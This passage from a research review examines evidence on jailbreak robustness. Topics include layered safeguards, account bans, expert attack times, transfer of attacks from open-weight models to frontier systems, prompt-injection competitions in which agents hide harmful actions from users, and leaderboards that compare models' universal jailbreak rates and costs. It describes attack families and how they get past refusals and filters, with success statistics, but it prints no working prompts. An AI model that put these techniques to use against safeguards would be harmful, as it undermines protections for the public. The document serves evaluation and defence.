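
| Attacks | Share of total | Pass the model | Pass the filter | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Skilled | 10% | 75% | 32% | 24% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 5% | 2.85% |

The averages are still 30% and 5%, but 2.85% of attacks get through, almost twice the 1.5% we get by multiplying the averages. A skilled attacker succeeds 24% of the time, so both figures understate the risk from the person the developer most needs to stop.

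Layers can also share a weakness. The UK AI Security Institute describes an attacker who talks to a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. If the capable model's safety training didn't cover it either, the attack gets past both layers. To make shared failures less likely, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of biological requests separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training should help against weaknesses that come from shared data or methods, but some attacks may be hard for any layer to detect.

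Account enforcement changes the arithmetic by limiting the number of attempts. With independent layers, each attempt in the original example has a 70% chance of a refusal, a 28.5% chance of getting past the model and hitting the filter, and a 1.5% chance of success. Without any limit, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. Now suppose the provider bans an account the third time the filter blocks it. Of the attempts that get past the model, 95% hit the filter, so the chance of a success before the ban is:

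1 − 0.95³ = 14%

An attacker who can open ten accounts again has about a 78% chance of success. Bans therefore make the attack harder but don't rule it out, and they help more when new accounts are harder to get. Real attackers also learn from being blocked, and real enforcement is slower and less predictable than in this calculation.

If a study finds an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% on a downloaded model, adding a filter could lower the ASR on the same attacks by any amount, even to zero, but couldn't raise it. On a frontier system, the ASR before filtering would also be different, because the model has had different training.

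### Measuring robustness in hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 has the best public evidence on how well these protections work. It measures them by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, not by ASR. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. It must extract forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it.

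The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the older system using a publicly known weakness. The newer system took over seven hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the final ASR alone would not show the roughly 40-fold difference in effort. The scores close to 100% in Young's study have the same limitation.

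The factor of 40 is very uncertain because it compares only one search on each system. If the chance of finding a jailbreak were constant from minute to minute, a 95% interval for the ratio of the average search times would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. That assumption fits poorly here because the expert already knew about the older system's weakness. The institute also has a good explanation for the improvement, which is that several companies had by then added safety training, real-time monitoring and faster patching. The newer system was almost certainly harder to break, but 40 is not a reliable conversion factor between ordinary and well-defended systems.

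Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same team's work, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and gives further examples:

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Older and newer system, biological misuse | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent systems from different providers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Other harms and biological misuse on one system | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

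The last comparison holds the system constant, so the difference comes from what the developer chose to protect. Some classifiers cover only one category of harm. Biological misuse may also be easier to guard against because fewer people have harmless reasons to ask about it. Many jailbreak papers use a broad mixture of requests about fraud, hate speech, malware and other harms. For most of these requests, a frontier system may be much easier to break than its results in the heavily defended biological category suggest.

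Open-weight models took less time to break than well-defended closed systems. (The summary published with Davies's talk says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but he doesn't give that figure in the talk.) But the institute found similar attack times for closed systems from less careful providers, and for less protected categories of request. Whether a system is closed is therefore a poor guide to how well it is defended. An expert may be able to break a mid-tier open-weight model about as quickly as a weakly defended frontier system, although equal attack times don't imply equal attack success rates.

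The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

### Changes in 2026

According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This helps explain why safeguards are strongest against biological requests. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

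OpenAI's tests of Astra give an idea of how much work it now takes to jailbreak such systems. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class processors, equivalent to running eight of them continuously for almost three years. That estimate covers only the model under attack, not the models attacking it. Much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming was also done with access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which an outside attacker wouldn't have. The automated search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI says it has addressed. A typical academic study has far less computing and, on a closed system, far less information, so its failure to break a frontier system would be weak evidence that nobody can.

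Four private organisations also tested Astra and reported no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack counted only if it got the model to do things the policies forbid without making it much worse at the task, so some forbidden responses may still have got through. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, which makes their failure more informative than an ordinary user's. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

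A system can also give undesirable answers without a jailbreak. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent Astra requests that it thought a model should refuse, and the version with safeguards refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 17.1% aren't necessarily failures under OpenAI's policy, since SecureBio decided what should be refused. Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, 95.3% compared with 99%. Studies of frontier systems therefore also need to test unmodified requests for comparison.

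Protection also still varies between providers. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that two of four frontier models given the same tests withstood them.

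## Do attacks found on open-weight models work on frontier systems?

Anyone can attack a downloaded model cheaply and in private, so an attacker might look for a jailbreak on an open-weight model and then try it on a frontier system. Researchers have tested this since 2023 and found success rates from 0% to over 90%. The rates vary so much because the studies transferred different things between different models, and because some tried only the strongest attacks.

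### Replaying a prompt or re-running a method

Replaying a jailbreak prompt on a new model is a different test from re-running the method that produced the prompt. For example, a visitor who found a question that worked on one museum's quiz assistant could try the same question on a similar assistant at another museum, or keep asking in roundabout ways until something works.

Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, did both with four open-weight models and 50 harmful requests. Their attack places the request at the end of a longer conversation, and an automated search makes up to 100 attempts to find a conversation that works. A model judge scores each response from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as a success and means the harmful answer is at least nearly complete.

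The search succeeded on 90% of the requests when run directly against GPT-OSS 120B, the most robust of the four models. Of the prompts that had worked on the other three models, between 2% and 24% succeeded when replayed on it. Part of this gap comes from the number of attempts, since a replayed prompt gets only one. But even when limited to 10 attempts per request, the search succeeded on 40% of the requests.

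In the same study, a fixed collection of human-written jailbreaks and the automated search both succeeded on 100% of the requests to Qwen3-8B. On GPT-OSS 120B, the fixed collection succeeded on 8% and the search on 90%, a difference that testing only the weaker model would have missed. A low success rate for replayed jailbreaks on a robust model is therefore weak evidence that the model would resist a method that adapts to it.

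The full set of replays, with the models in order from least to most robust:

| Prompts found on | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

Prompts replayed on a model less robust than the one they were found on succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 20% on a more robust model. The target's robustness mattered more than its size. Prompts from Qwen3-8B worked well on a Llama model almost nine times as large, but poorly on GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model than the Llama. The prompts that worked best on GPT-OSS 120B came from GPT-OSS 20B, which suggests that models from the same family share some weaknesses.

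### Early claims and the overfitting explanation

Interest in transfer grew in 2023, when Zou and colleagues published an attack that optimises a string of characters on an open-weight model, and Chao and colleagues published one in which a second model rewrites the request. Both attacks could produce prompts that also worked on closed models, so open-weight models seemed useful for preparing attacks on commercial ones. In later tests, such prompts often failed on a new target. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*.

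They prepared both attacks on Llama-2-7B and tried them on six other models, using 520 harmful requests:

| Target | Optimised characters | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 67.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 27.2% | 85.6% |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting. The search fits the added characters to the source model's parameters, so they lose much of their effect on a model with different parameters. To test this, they removed parts of a prompt one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the way the model interpreted the request's intent. In their example, the added characters accounted for 63% of the total effect on the source model but only 35% on Llama-2-13B. The harmful words had more influence on the larger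 model, and it refused.

Swapping the two halves of the added string cut its share from 63% to 40% on the source model itself. The string's effect therefore depends on its exact order, as expected if the search had overfitted. But a string can be sensitive to order without being specific to one model, so this test is only indirect evidence.

The success rates partly fit the overfitting explanation. Rewritten requests, which are in ordinary language, varied much less in success rate between targets than the optimised strings did. But overfitting doesn't explain why the strings worked better on GPT-4 and o1-preview than on Llama-2-13B, a larger version of the source model. The targets' safety training presumably matters too.

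All of these rates are rough, because a response counted as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. Lin and colleagues also designed a word-substitution attack to avoid overfitting, which scored 97.7% on GPT-4. The rate fell to 63.6% when a success also required GPT-4 to judge the response harmful. The choice of requests mattered even more for the optimised strings, which scored 27.2% on GPT-4 with the 520 requests and 87% with another set of 100. The main tests also seem to have allowed several queries to the target per request, so they may not be pure replays.

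### Do similar models share weaknesses?

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, June 2025) proposes a more general explanation. It argues that jailbreaks exploit how models represent text internally, so a jailbreak that works on one model should also work on others with similar representations.

The study tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten responses, and the prompt succeeds if at least one response scores 0.5 or higher.

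To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal activity at the end of each. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 others that produced the most similar activity in that model. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their lists:

similarity = entries in both models' lists / entries in either model's lists

If the two lists for a prompt typically share 60 of their 100 entries, the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43.

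For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). Their measure is the chance that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a prompt that failed, so 50% is no better than guessing. Strength predicted success well for all the most similar pairs, and for less similar pairs it sometimes did so well and sometimes poorly. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary.

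The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and the paper takes this as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six models are that large, which gives just 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one open-weight model to imitate another's responses to harmless requests, in three pairs. Similarity rose in each pair, for example from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated. This is better evidence than a correlation, but fine-tuning changes a model in other ways, and the experiment covered only three pairs.

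The study's main sample includes no closed systems. Its similarity measure also requires a record of a model's internal activity, so an outsider can't use it to predict whether a jailbreak will work on a closed frontier system. The imitation experiment suggests a way around this, because it needs only the target's ordinary responses, but its targets were also open-weight models.

Shared representations and overfitting are compatible explanations, because the two papers studied different kinds of transfer. Angell and colleagues mostly took existing strategies and checked whether the same prompts worked on two models, while Lin and colleagues took prompts that a search had fitted to one model. A prompt can exploit a weakness that many models share and still work less well on others because the search fitted its details to one model.

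In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied what predicts whether a string optimised for one harmful request also works on others. They generated 10,000 strings on each of four open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. A string was more likely to work on new requests if it pushed the model's internal activity strongly away from the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests was a weak predictor, accounting for less than 5% of the variation on every model.

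Ball and colleagues also found that strings from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen2.5 than Qwen2.5's strings worked on Llama 3.2. That matches the pattern in the replays by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, although Llama 3.2 was the smaller model here, with 1 billion parameters to Qwen2.5's 3 billion. None of the four models is close to a frontier system.

### Two competitions with frontier models

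Two public competitions run by Gray Swan provide much larger tests with frontier models. Most of their evidence concerns prompt injection, a related but different problem from jailbreaking. A model has to detect that a request is harmful to resist a jailbreak, whereas resisting an injection requires detecting that an instruction comes from someone with no right to give it, even if the action would be fine had the user asked for it.

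*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the 2025 competition, injections hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7%. Injection success rates are therefore a poor estimate of jailbreak success rates, although the two kinds of attack may transfer between models in similar patterns.

After the competition, the researchers replayed successful attacks from each model on the others. Attacks that beat the more robust models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition, so nobody had tailored the attacks to them.

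Some attacks worked in many scenarios with only small changes. Closed models were not always harder to attack than open-weight ones. One template succeeded in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three closed Gemini models, but in only 33% on the open-weight models Llama 3.3 70B and Command-R.

In the second competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, March 2026). In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

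Those rates describe people attacking each model directly. To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 of the successful attacks and replayed them on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | – | 44% to 81% |
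| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Qwen3 VL 235B is an open-weight model far larger than those most jailbreak papers use. Many attacks developed on it worked on weaker targets, but they almost never worked on the two most robust closed models, so practising on Qwen would have taught an attacker little about how to beat Opus.

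Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. But some asymmetry would appear whatever the attacks exploit. Suppose researchers try 1,000 prompts on a weak model and a strong one. The weak model falls to 100 of them and the strong one to 5, and 4 prompts beat both:

- Transfer from the strong model to the weak one is 4/5, or 80%.
- Transfer from the weak model to the strong one is 4/100, or 4%.

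Both transfer rates count the same four prompts, so they differ by the same factor as the models' own success rates, which is 20 here. A better sign of a shared weakness is that prompts that work on one model succeed more often on the other than prompts do overall. In the example, 4% of the prompts that work on the weak model also work on the strong one, compared with 0.5% of all prompts.

In the competition, the gap was wider than this arithmetic would produce. Attacks developed on Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model, and no model's ordinary success rate was more than 17 times that of Opus. Attacks developed on Qwen should therefore have succeeded on Opus at least 2.6% of the time (44% divided by 17), but none did. The calculation assumes that people tried the same attacks on both models, which they didn't. They could see a model's replies and presumably stopped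 refining an attack once it worked, so attacks on a weak model may have been less developed. The paper proposes that attacks on robust models might also exploit something more fundamental, but these results can't separate the two explanations.

### The 95 attacks on Qwen

Along with their results, Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. The researchers chose these 95 because they hadn't transferred, so the set is not evidence of a 0% transfer rate. They shared the attacks on closed models only with the companies concerned and with the UK and US government institutes.

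Replaying the 95 attacks on the same closed models should give a success rate near zero, whatever the true transfer rate is. Estimating that rate requires taking all successful attacks on Qwen, or a random sample of them, and counting how many work on each closed model. The results in the table are much better evidence because they come from a sample chosen without regard to transfer.

### Forty strong jailbreaks on closed models

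Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also replayed jailbreaks on closed models, which is closer to the question than prompt injection. They took 40 prompts that had received the top score of 5 on GPT-OSS 120B and sent them unchanged to five models:

| Target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
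| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 5% |

With 40 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 82% for GPT-5 and from about 9% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.7, so the difference between them is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper attributes it to Anthropic's safety training. But the researchers reached the closed models through public interfaces, where a provider may also run filters, so the difference could come from the training or the filters.

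These results show that prompts found on an open-weight model can work on closed models from several developers. The source model and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, which might have helped the prompts transfer, but the prompts worked equally well on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

The 70% figure needs some caution, though. All 40 prompts had scored 5 on the source model, but only 17.5% scored 5 on GPT-5. The 70% includes answers that would have been too weak to get a prompt into the set. GPT-OSS 120B was both the source model and the judge, and nobody checked its scores against human labels. Since the search kept the prompts this judge rated highest, it may have favoured responses that the judge overrates. A comparison with the plain requests would also help.

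GPT-OSS 120B is larger than the usual mid-tier model, and the study didn't test prompts from its three smaller models on closed models. Only a direct test would show how often those prompts transfer, because multiplying the rates for each step could give the wrong answer. If 2% of prompts from Qwen3-8B work on GPT-OSS 120B, and 70% of prompts from GPT-OSS 120B work on GPT-5, the product is 1.4%. But some prompts from Qwen3-8B could work on GPT-5 and fail on GPT-OSS 120B, and the few that do work on GPT-OSS 120B might be unusually strong.

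Re-running a method on a frontier system may be more effective than replaying prompts it produced on another model. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues cite concurrent work by Hung and colleagues, who optimised attacks directly against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash and reported success rates of at least 90% on both. That was a different attack, so the gap between 70% and 90% doesn't measure the benefit of adapting. Adapting to the target also doesn't guarantee success. Panfilov and colleagues ran the same methods afresh on every target and found that success was lower on more capable targets.

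### When almost nothing transfers

A contest with a simulated bank produced a very different result. Participants competed for a $6,500 prize pool by trying to talk an AI payment agent into sending money to recipients that its rules didn't allow. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 of their attempts on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Unlike the studies above, it replayed failed attempts as well as successful ones.

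In the settings where the agent could pay some recipients but not others, there were 2,809 attacks. Replaying only the last message of each produced ten successes, and each of those attacks beat exactly one model. Replaying whole conversations worked better:

| Models beaten | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| none | 2,736 |
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

No attack worked on more than five of the 14 models. The 73 successful attacks produced 130 successes, and an attack that worked on one model worked, on average, on about 9% of the other 13. This transfer rate is low compared with the competitions, but it is more than 25 times the 0.35% success rate of all the replayed conversations, so the models do share weaknesses.

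One technique, which came from eight contest sessions, produced 111 of the 130 successes and worked on seven of the 14 models. Without those sessions, the study would have found very little transfer, so the 9% reflects that technique more than attacks on payment agents in general.

The success rates are also low because Uchibeke defined success strictly, counting an attack only if money went to a forbidden recipient. The software could check this without a judge. In one setting, 809 of 1,293 prompts (63%) got all 14 models to request a payment, but all of those payments went to approved recipients. Counting any payment request as a success would have made the attacks appear to transfer almost universally.

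The provider's input filter also blocked 538 tests on GPT-6 Astra before they reached the model. Uchibeke counted these as failed attacks, which is right for measuring a deployed system but doesn't show whether the model itself would have resisted them. Uchibeke's company makes the payment check that the study was designed to evaluate. This conflict of interest gives little reason to doubt the low success rates, because higher rates against unprotected models would have made the product look more useful.

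### Does selection inflate reported transfer?

Most transfer studies replay only attacks that have already worked somewhere, which can raise the success rate. In Dziemian and colleagues' results, replayed attacks succeeded about five times as often as the original attempts on both models tested here, Claude Opus 4.5 (2.5% compared with 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (45% compared with 8.5%). Part of that difference arises because participants in the competition submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest counted as failures.

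The replayed set also included attacks that had originally succeeded against the target itself. Opus's 2.5% success rate on 2,679 attacks amounts to about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus worked again, so at least 22 of the 67 successes involved no transfer between models. Without those 44 attacks, the success rate on Opus would be at most about 1.7%.

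Choosing attacks by their strength adds to the effect. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks that were stronger on the source model were more likely to work on the target, so a set of only the strongest will transfer better than a typical one. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used such a set when they sent their 40 top-scoring prompts to closed models. The 70% success rate on GPT-5 is a reasonable guide to what an attacker with a similar collection might achieve, but it probably overstates the chance that an ordinary jailbreak from the same source model would work.

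Noise can instead make transfer look weaker than it is. Angell and colleagues found that for nearly one prompt in five, a model's ten responses ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest. If a prompt works only half the time on its source model, a 40% success rate on another model is good transfer, but it looks like a loss of more than half to anyone who assumes the prompt always works on the source. A replay study is easier to interpret if it also replays the attacks on the source model and reports that success rate.

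Even if each prompt rarely succeeds, an attacker who tries a large collection can have a high chance that at least one works, just as repeated attempts can raise an attack success rate (ASR). That chance is lower when the prompts resemble each other, because similar prompts tend to fail together.

None of these studies tests whether journals and researchers favour high transfer rates. Such a bias is plausible, especially in papers that introduce a new attack, because transfer to a well-known closed model makes the attack look more important. Lin and colleagues' word-substitution paper and *ContextualJailbreak* both introduced new attacks and reported high rates, while Uchibeke, who registered the analysis plan in advance, found low ones. But these studies differ in tasks, models and definitions of success, so the contrast is weak evidence of publication bias.

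Testing published prompts, by contrast, probably understates transfer. Researchers often withhold attacks that work on commercial systems, as Dziemian and colleagues did, and Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues shared their full collection only with the affected providers. Providers can also patch attacks that become public. Someone who tries published jailbreaks on a frontier system may therefore see less transfer than the papers reported, and less than an attacker with unpublished prompts would get.

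A transfer rate can also go out of date when new models are released. The same collection of attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model because the collection included attacks that people had developed against the older one. But even if all of those attacks had worked again, excluding them would leave a success rate of at least 36% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than twice the rate against Gemini 3 Pro.

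## What do tests under one protocol show?

Replayed attacks can succeed on most requests to one frontier model and hardly any to another. If such differences are common, frontier systems may vary too much to be treated as one group when asking whether mid-tier results carry over. Comparing success rates from separate studies isn't enough to show how common the differences are, because the studies use different requests, attempt limits and judges. Several groups have tested many models under the same protocol, which removes most of these problems.

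### Four flagship models, 1,500 attacks

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published tests of four companies' flagship models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. All four are closed, and the testers used the companies' paid interfaces, so a company's filters could stop an attack even if the model didn't.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some place the harmful request inside a story or document, some add a persona or an appeal to authority, and some encode the text. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random to use as attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. All the attacks were static, meaning nobody changed them in response to the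 target's replies.

The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and dropped it if fewer than 4 worked. They then repeated this with 24 other requests and a minimum of 12 successes. An attack at the 75% threshold would pass the 8-request screen about 97% of the time, so the screening should have missed few universal jailbreaks.

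| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Of the expert's 500 attacks, 77% were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on the other two models. These rates vary too much for a single figure to describe all four frontier models, and a result from a mid-tier model could be close to one model's rate and far from the others.

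The differences seem to persist from one release to the next. Timm and colleagues also tested the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and again found no universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.3 had many, as did its successor, Grok 4.5. The differences also depend on the domain. In biology, none of the random attacks was a universal jailbreak for any of the four flagship models. Ten of the expert's biology attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

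On the two weaker models, the random and expert-built attacks exposed much the same weak points. Their average success rates across the ten combinations of model and domain had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. But the expert found far more universal jailbreaks from half as many attacks, about 6 times as many on Grok 4.5 and 13 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The judge probably undercounted successful jailbreaks. It counted a response as a success only if three automated scores agreed. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, this method missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those error rates apply throughout, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to measure 75%. An attack with a true rate of 90% would measure about 69%, too low to count.

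We don't know how often the judge misses jailbreaks on the more robust models, because the sample contained no real jailbreaks of them. Of the 600 responses, 200 came from these models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The labellers at first marked five GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks, but a second review reversed all five.

### What "none found" means

If a share *q* of all possible attacks are universal jailbreaks, someone who picks attacks at random will need an average of 1/*q* attacks to find one. Zero successes in 1,000 attacks are compatible with any *q* from 0 to about 0.3%, by the same zero-success formula as before. The search would take about 330 attacks on average if *q* were 0.3%, and would never succeed if *q* were 0. The test can therefore show that the average is probably above about 330 attacks, but it can't put an upper limit on it.

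Timm and colleagues estimate this lower bound at $14,200. The figure is an average, so a lucky attacker could pay far less. It also doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break, because every combination of model and domain without a universal jailbreak gets the same bound, even Grok 4.5 in biology. The estimate assumes that the attacker uses FAR.AI's tools and set of techniques, so a different kind of attack could be much cheaper.

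The cost estimates for the weaker models are also rough. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total spent on testing it with random attacks, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be near-copies of each other. A more elaborate estimate, which allows for this and for the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably, is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two methods differ most on cyber requests to Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost there at $24, the lowest of any domain, while the more elaborate method gives $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 broke. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

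The largest gap in the test is the lack of adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because of the cost. Running a separate search against the live target is affordable for a handful of requests, but not for 1,500 attacks and hundreds of requests on each model. They say adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static ones stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore probably overstates the robustness of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more than that of the other two models. On GPT-OSS 120B, as described earlier, an adaptive search did far better than a fixed collection of jailbreaks.

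### Three models from one developer

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, did use adaptive attacks, on three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which developed the testing software. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy violations to malware, and four families of attack:

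- In tree search, an attacker model writes several prompts, drops the weak ones and develops the rest using the target's replies.
- In iterative refinement, it rewrites a prompt after each refusal.
- In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing any replies.
- Fixed obfuscation encodes the request, splits it up or puts it into a standard template.

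| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The attack families rank in the same order on every model they were tested on, but their success rates vary widely. Persuasion succeeds less often than tree search on all three models, yet its success rate on Fable 5.1 is 18 times its rate on Fable 5, even though these are successive models from one developer.

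The order of the top two families, tree search and iterative refinement, is less certain than it appears in the table. Iterative refinement covered only 27 of the 55 subcategories on Fable 5. In the three categories where it seems to have covered every request, it produced 156 confirmed jailbreaks, compared with 117 for tree search. Iterative refinement also did better on cybersecurity requests on Opus 4.8, at 18.5% compared with 11.4% for tree search.

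The persuasion rates also need caution, because Franco changed the attacker model between rounds. One version of Qwen, with its refusals removed, attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer version attacked Fable 5.1 some months later. Each persuasion attack gets only one try, so its success depends heavily on how well the attacker model writes. Some of the 18-fold difference may reflect a better attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker would also have increased the success of tree search, and that this gap disappears among attempts that received a reply. But the paper's results for those attempts are 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, and persuasion still succeeded seven times as often on Opus 4.8.

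Five models from five companies, none of them Anthropic, judged the responses. A response counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated it harmful. The judges rated only responses that a scoring model had already flagged during the attack, so they could remove false positives but not recover jailbreaks the scorer had missed. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20% of the flagged responses harmful, while the other four each rated 58% to 67% harmful. A response that Gemini rated harmless therefore counted as a jailbreak only if all four of the others rated it harmful.

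The voting rule affects which model looks worst. The rates below combine tree search and persuasion, the two families that all three models faced:

| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule for counting the judges' votes. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough to confirm a jailbreak, but three times better if the judges must be unanimous. People read only small samples of the confirmed jailbreaks, so the order is better supported than the exact rates.

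Fable 5 also returned nothing in 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), but persuasion success rates still differed greatly, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes largely from declining to engage. That may help explain the result, but the rate over all attempts is a better measure of how often an attack works, because an attacker gets nothing from an empty reply and the requests Fable 5 answered may have been easier or harder than the ones it didn't.

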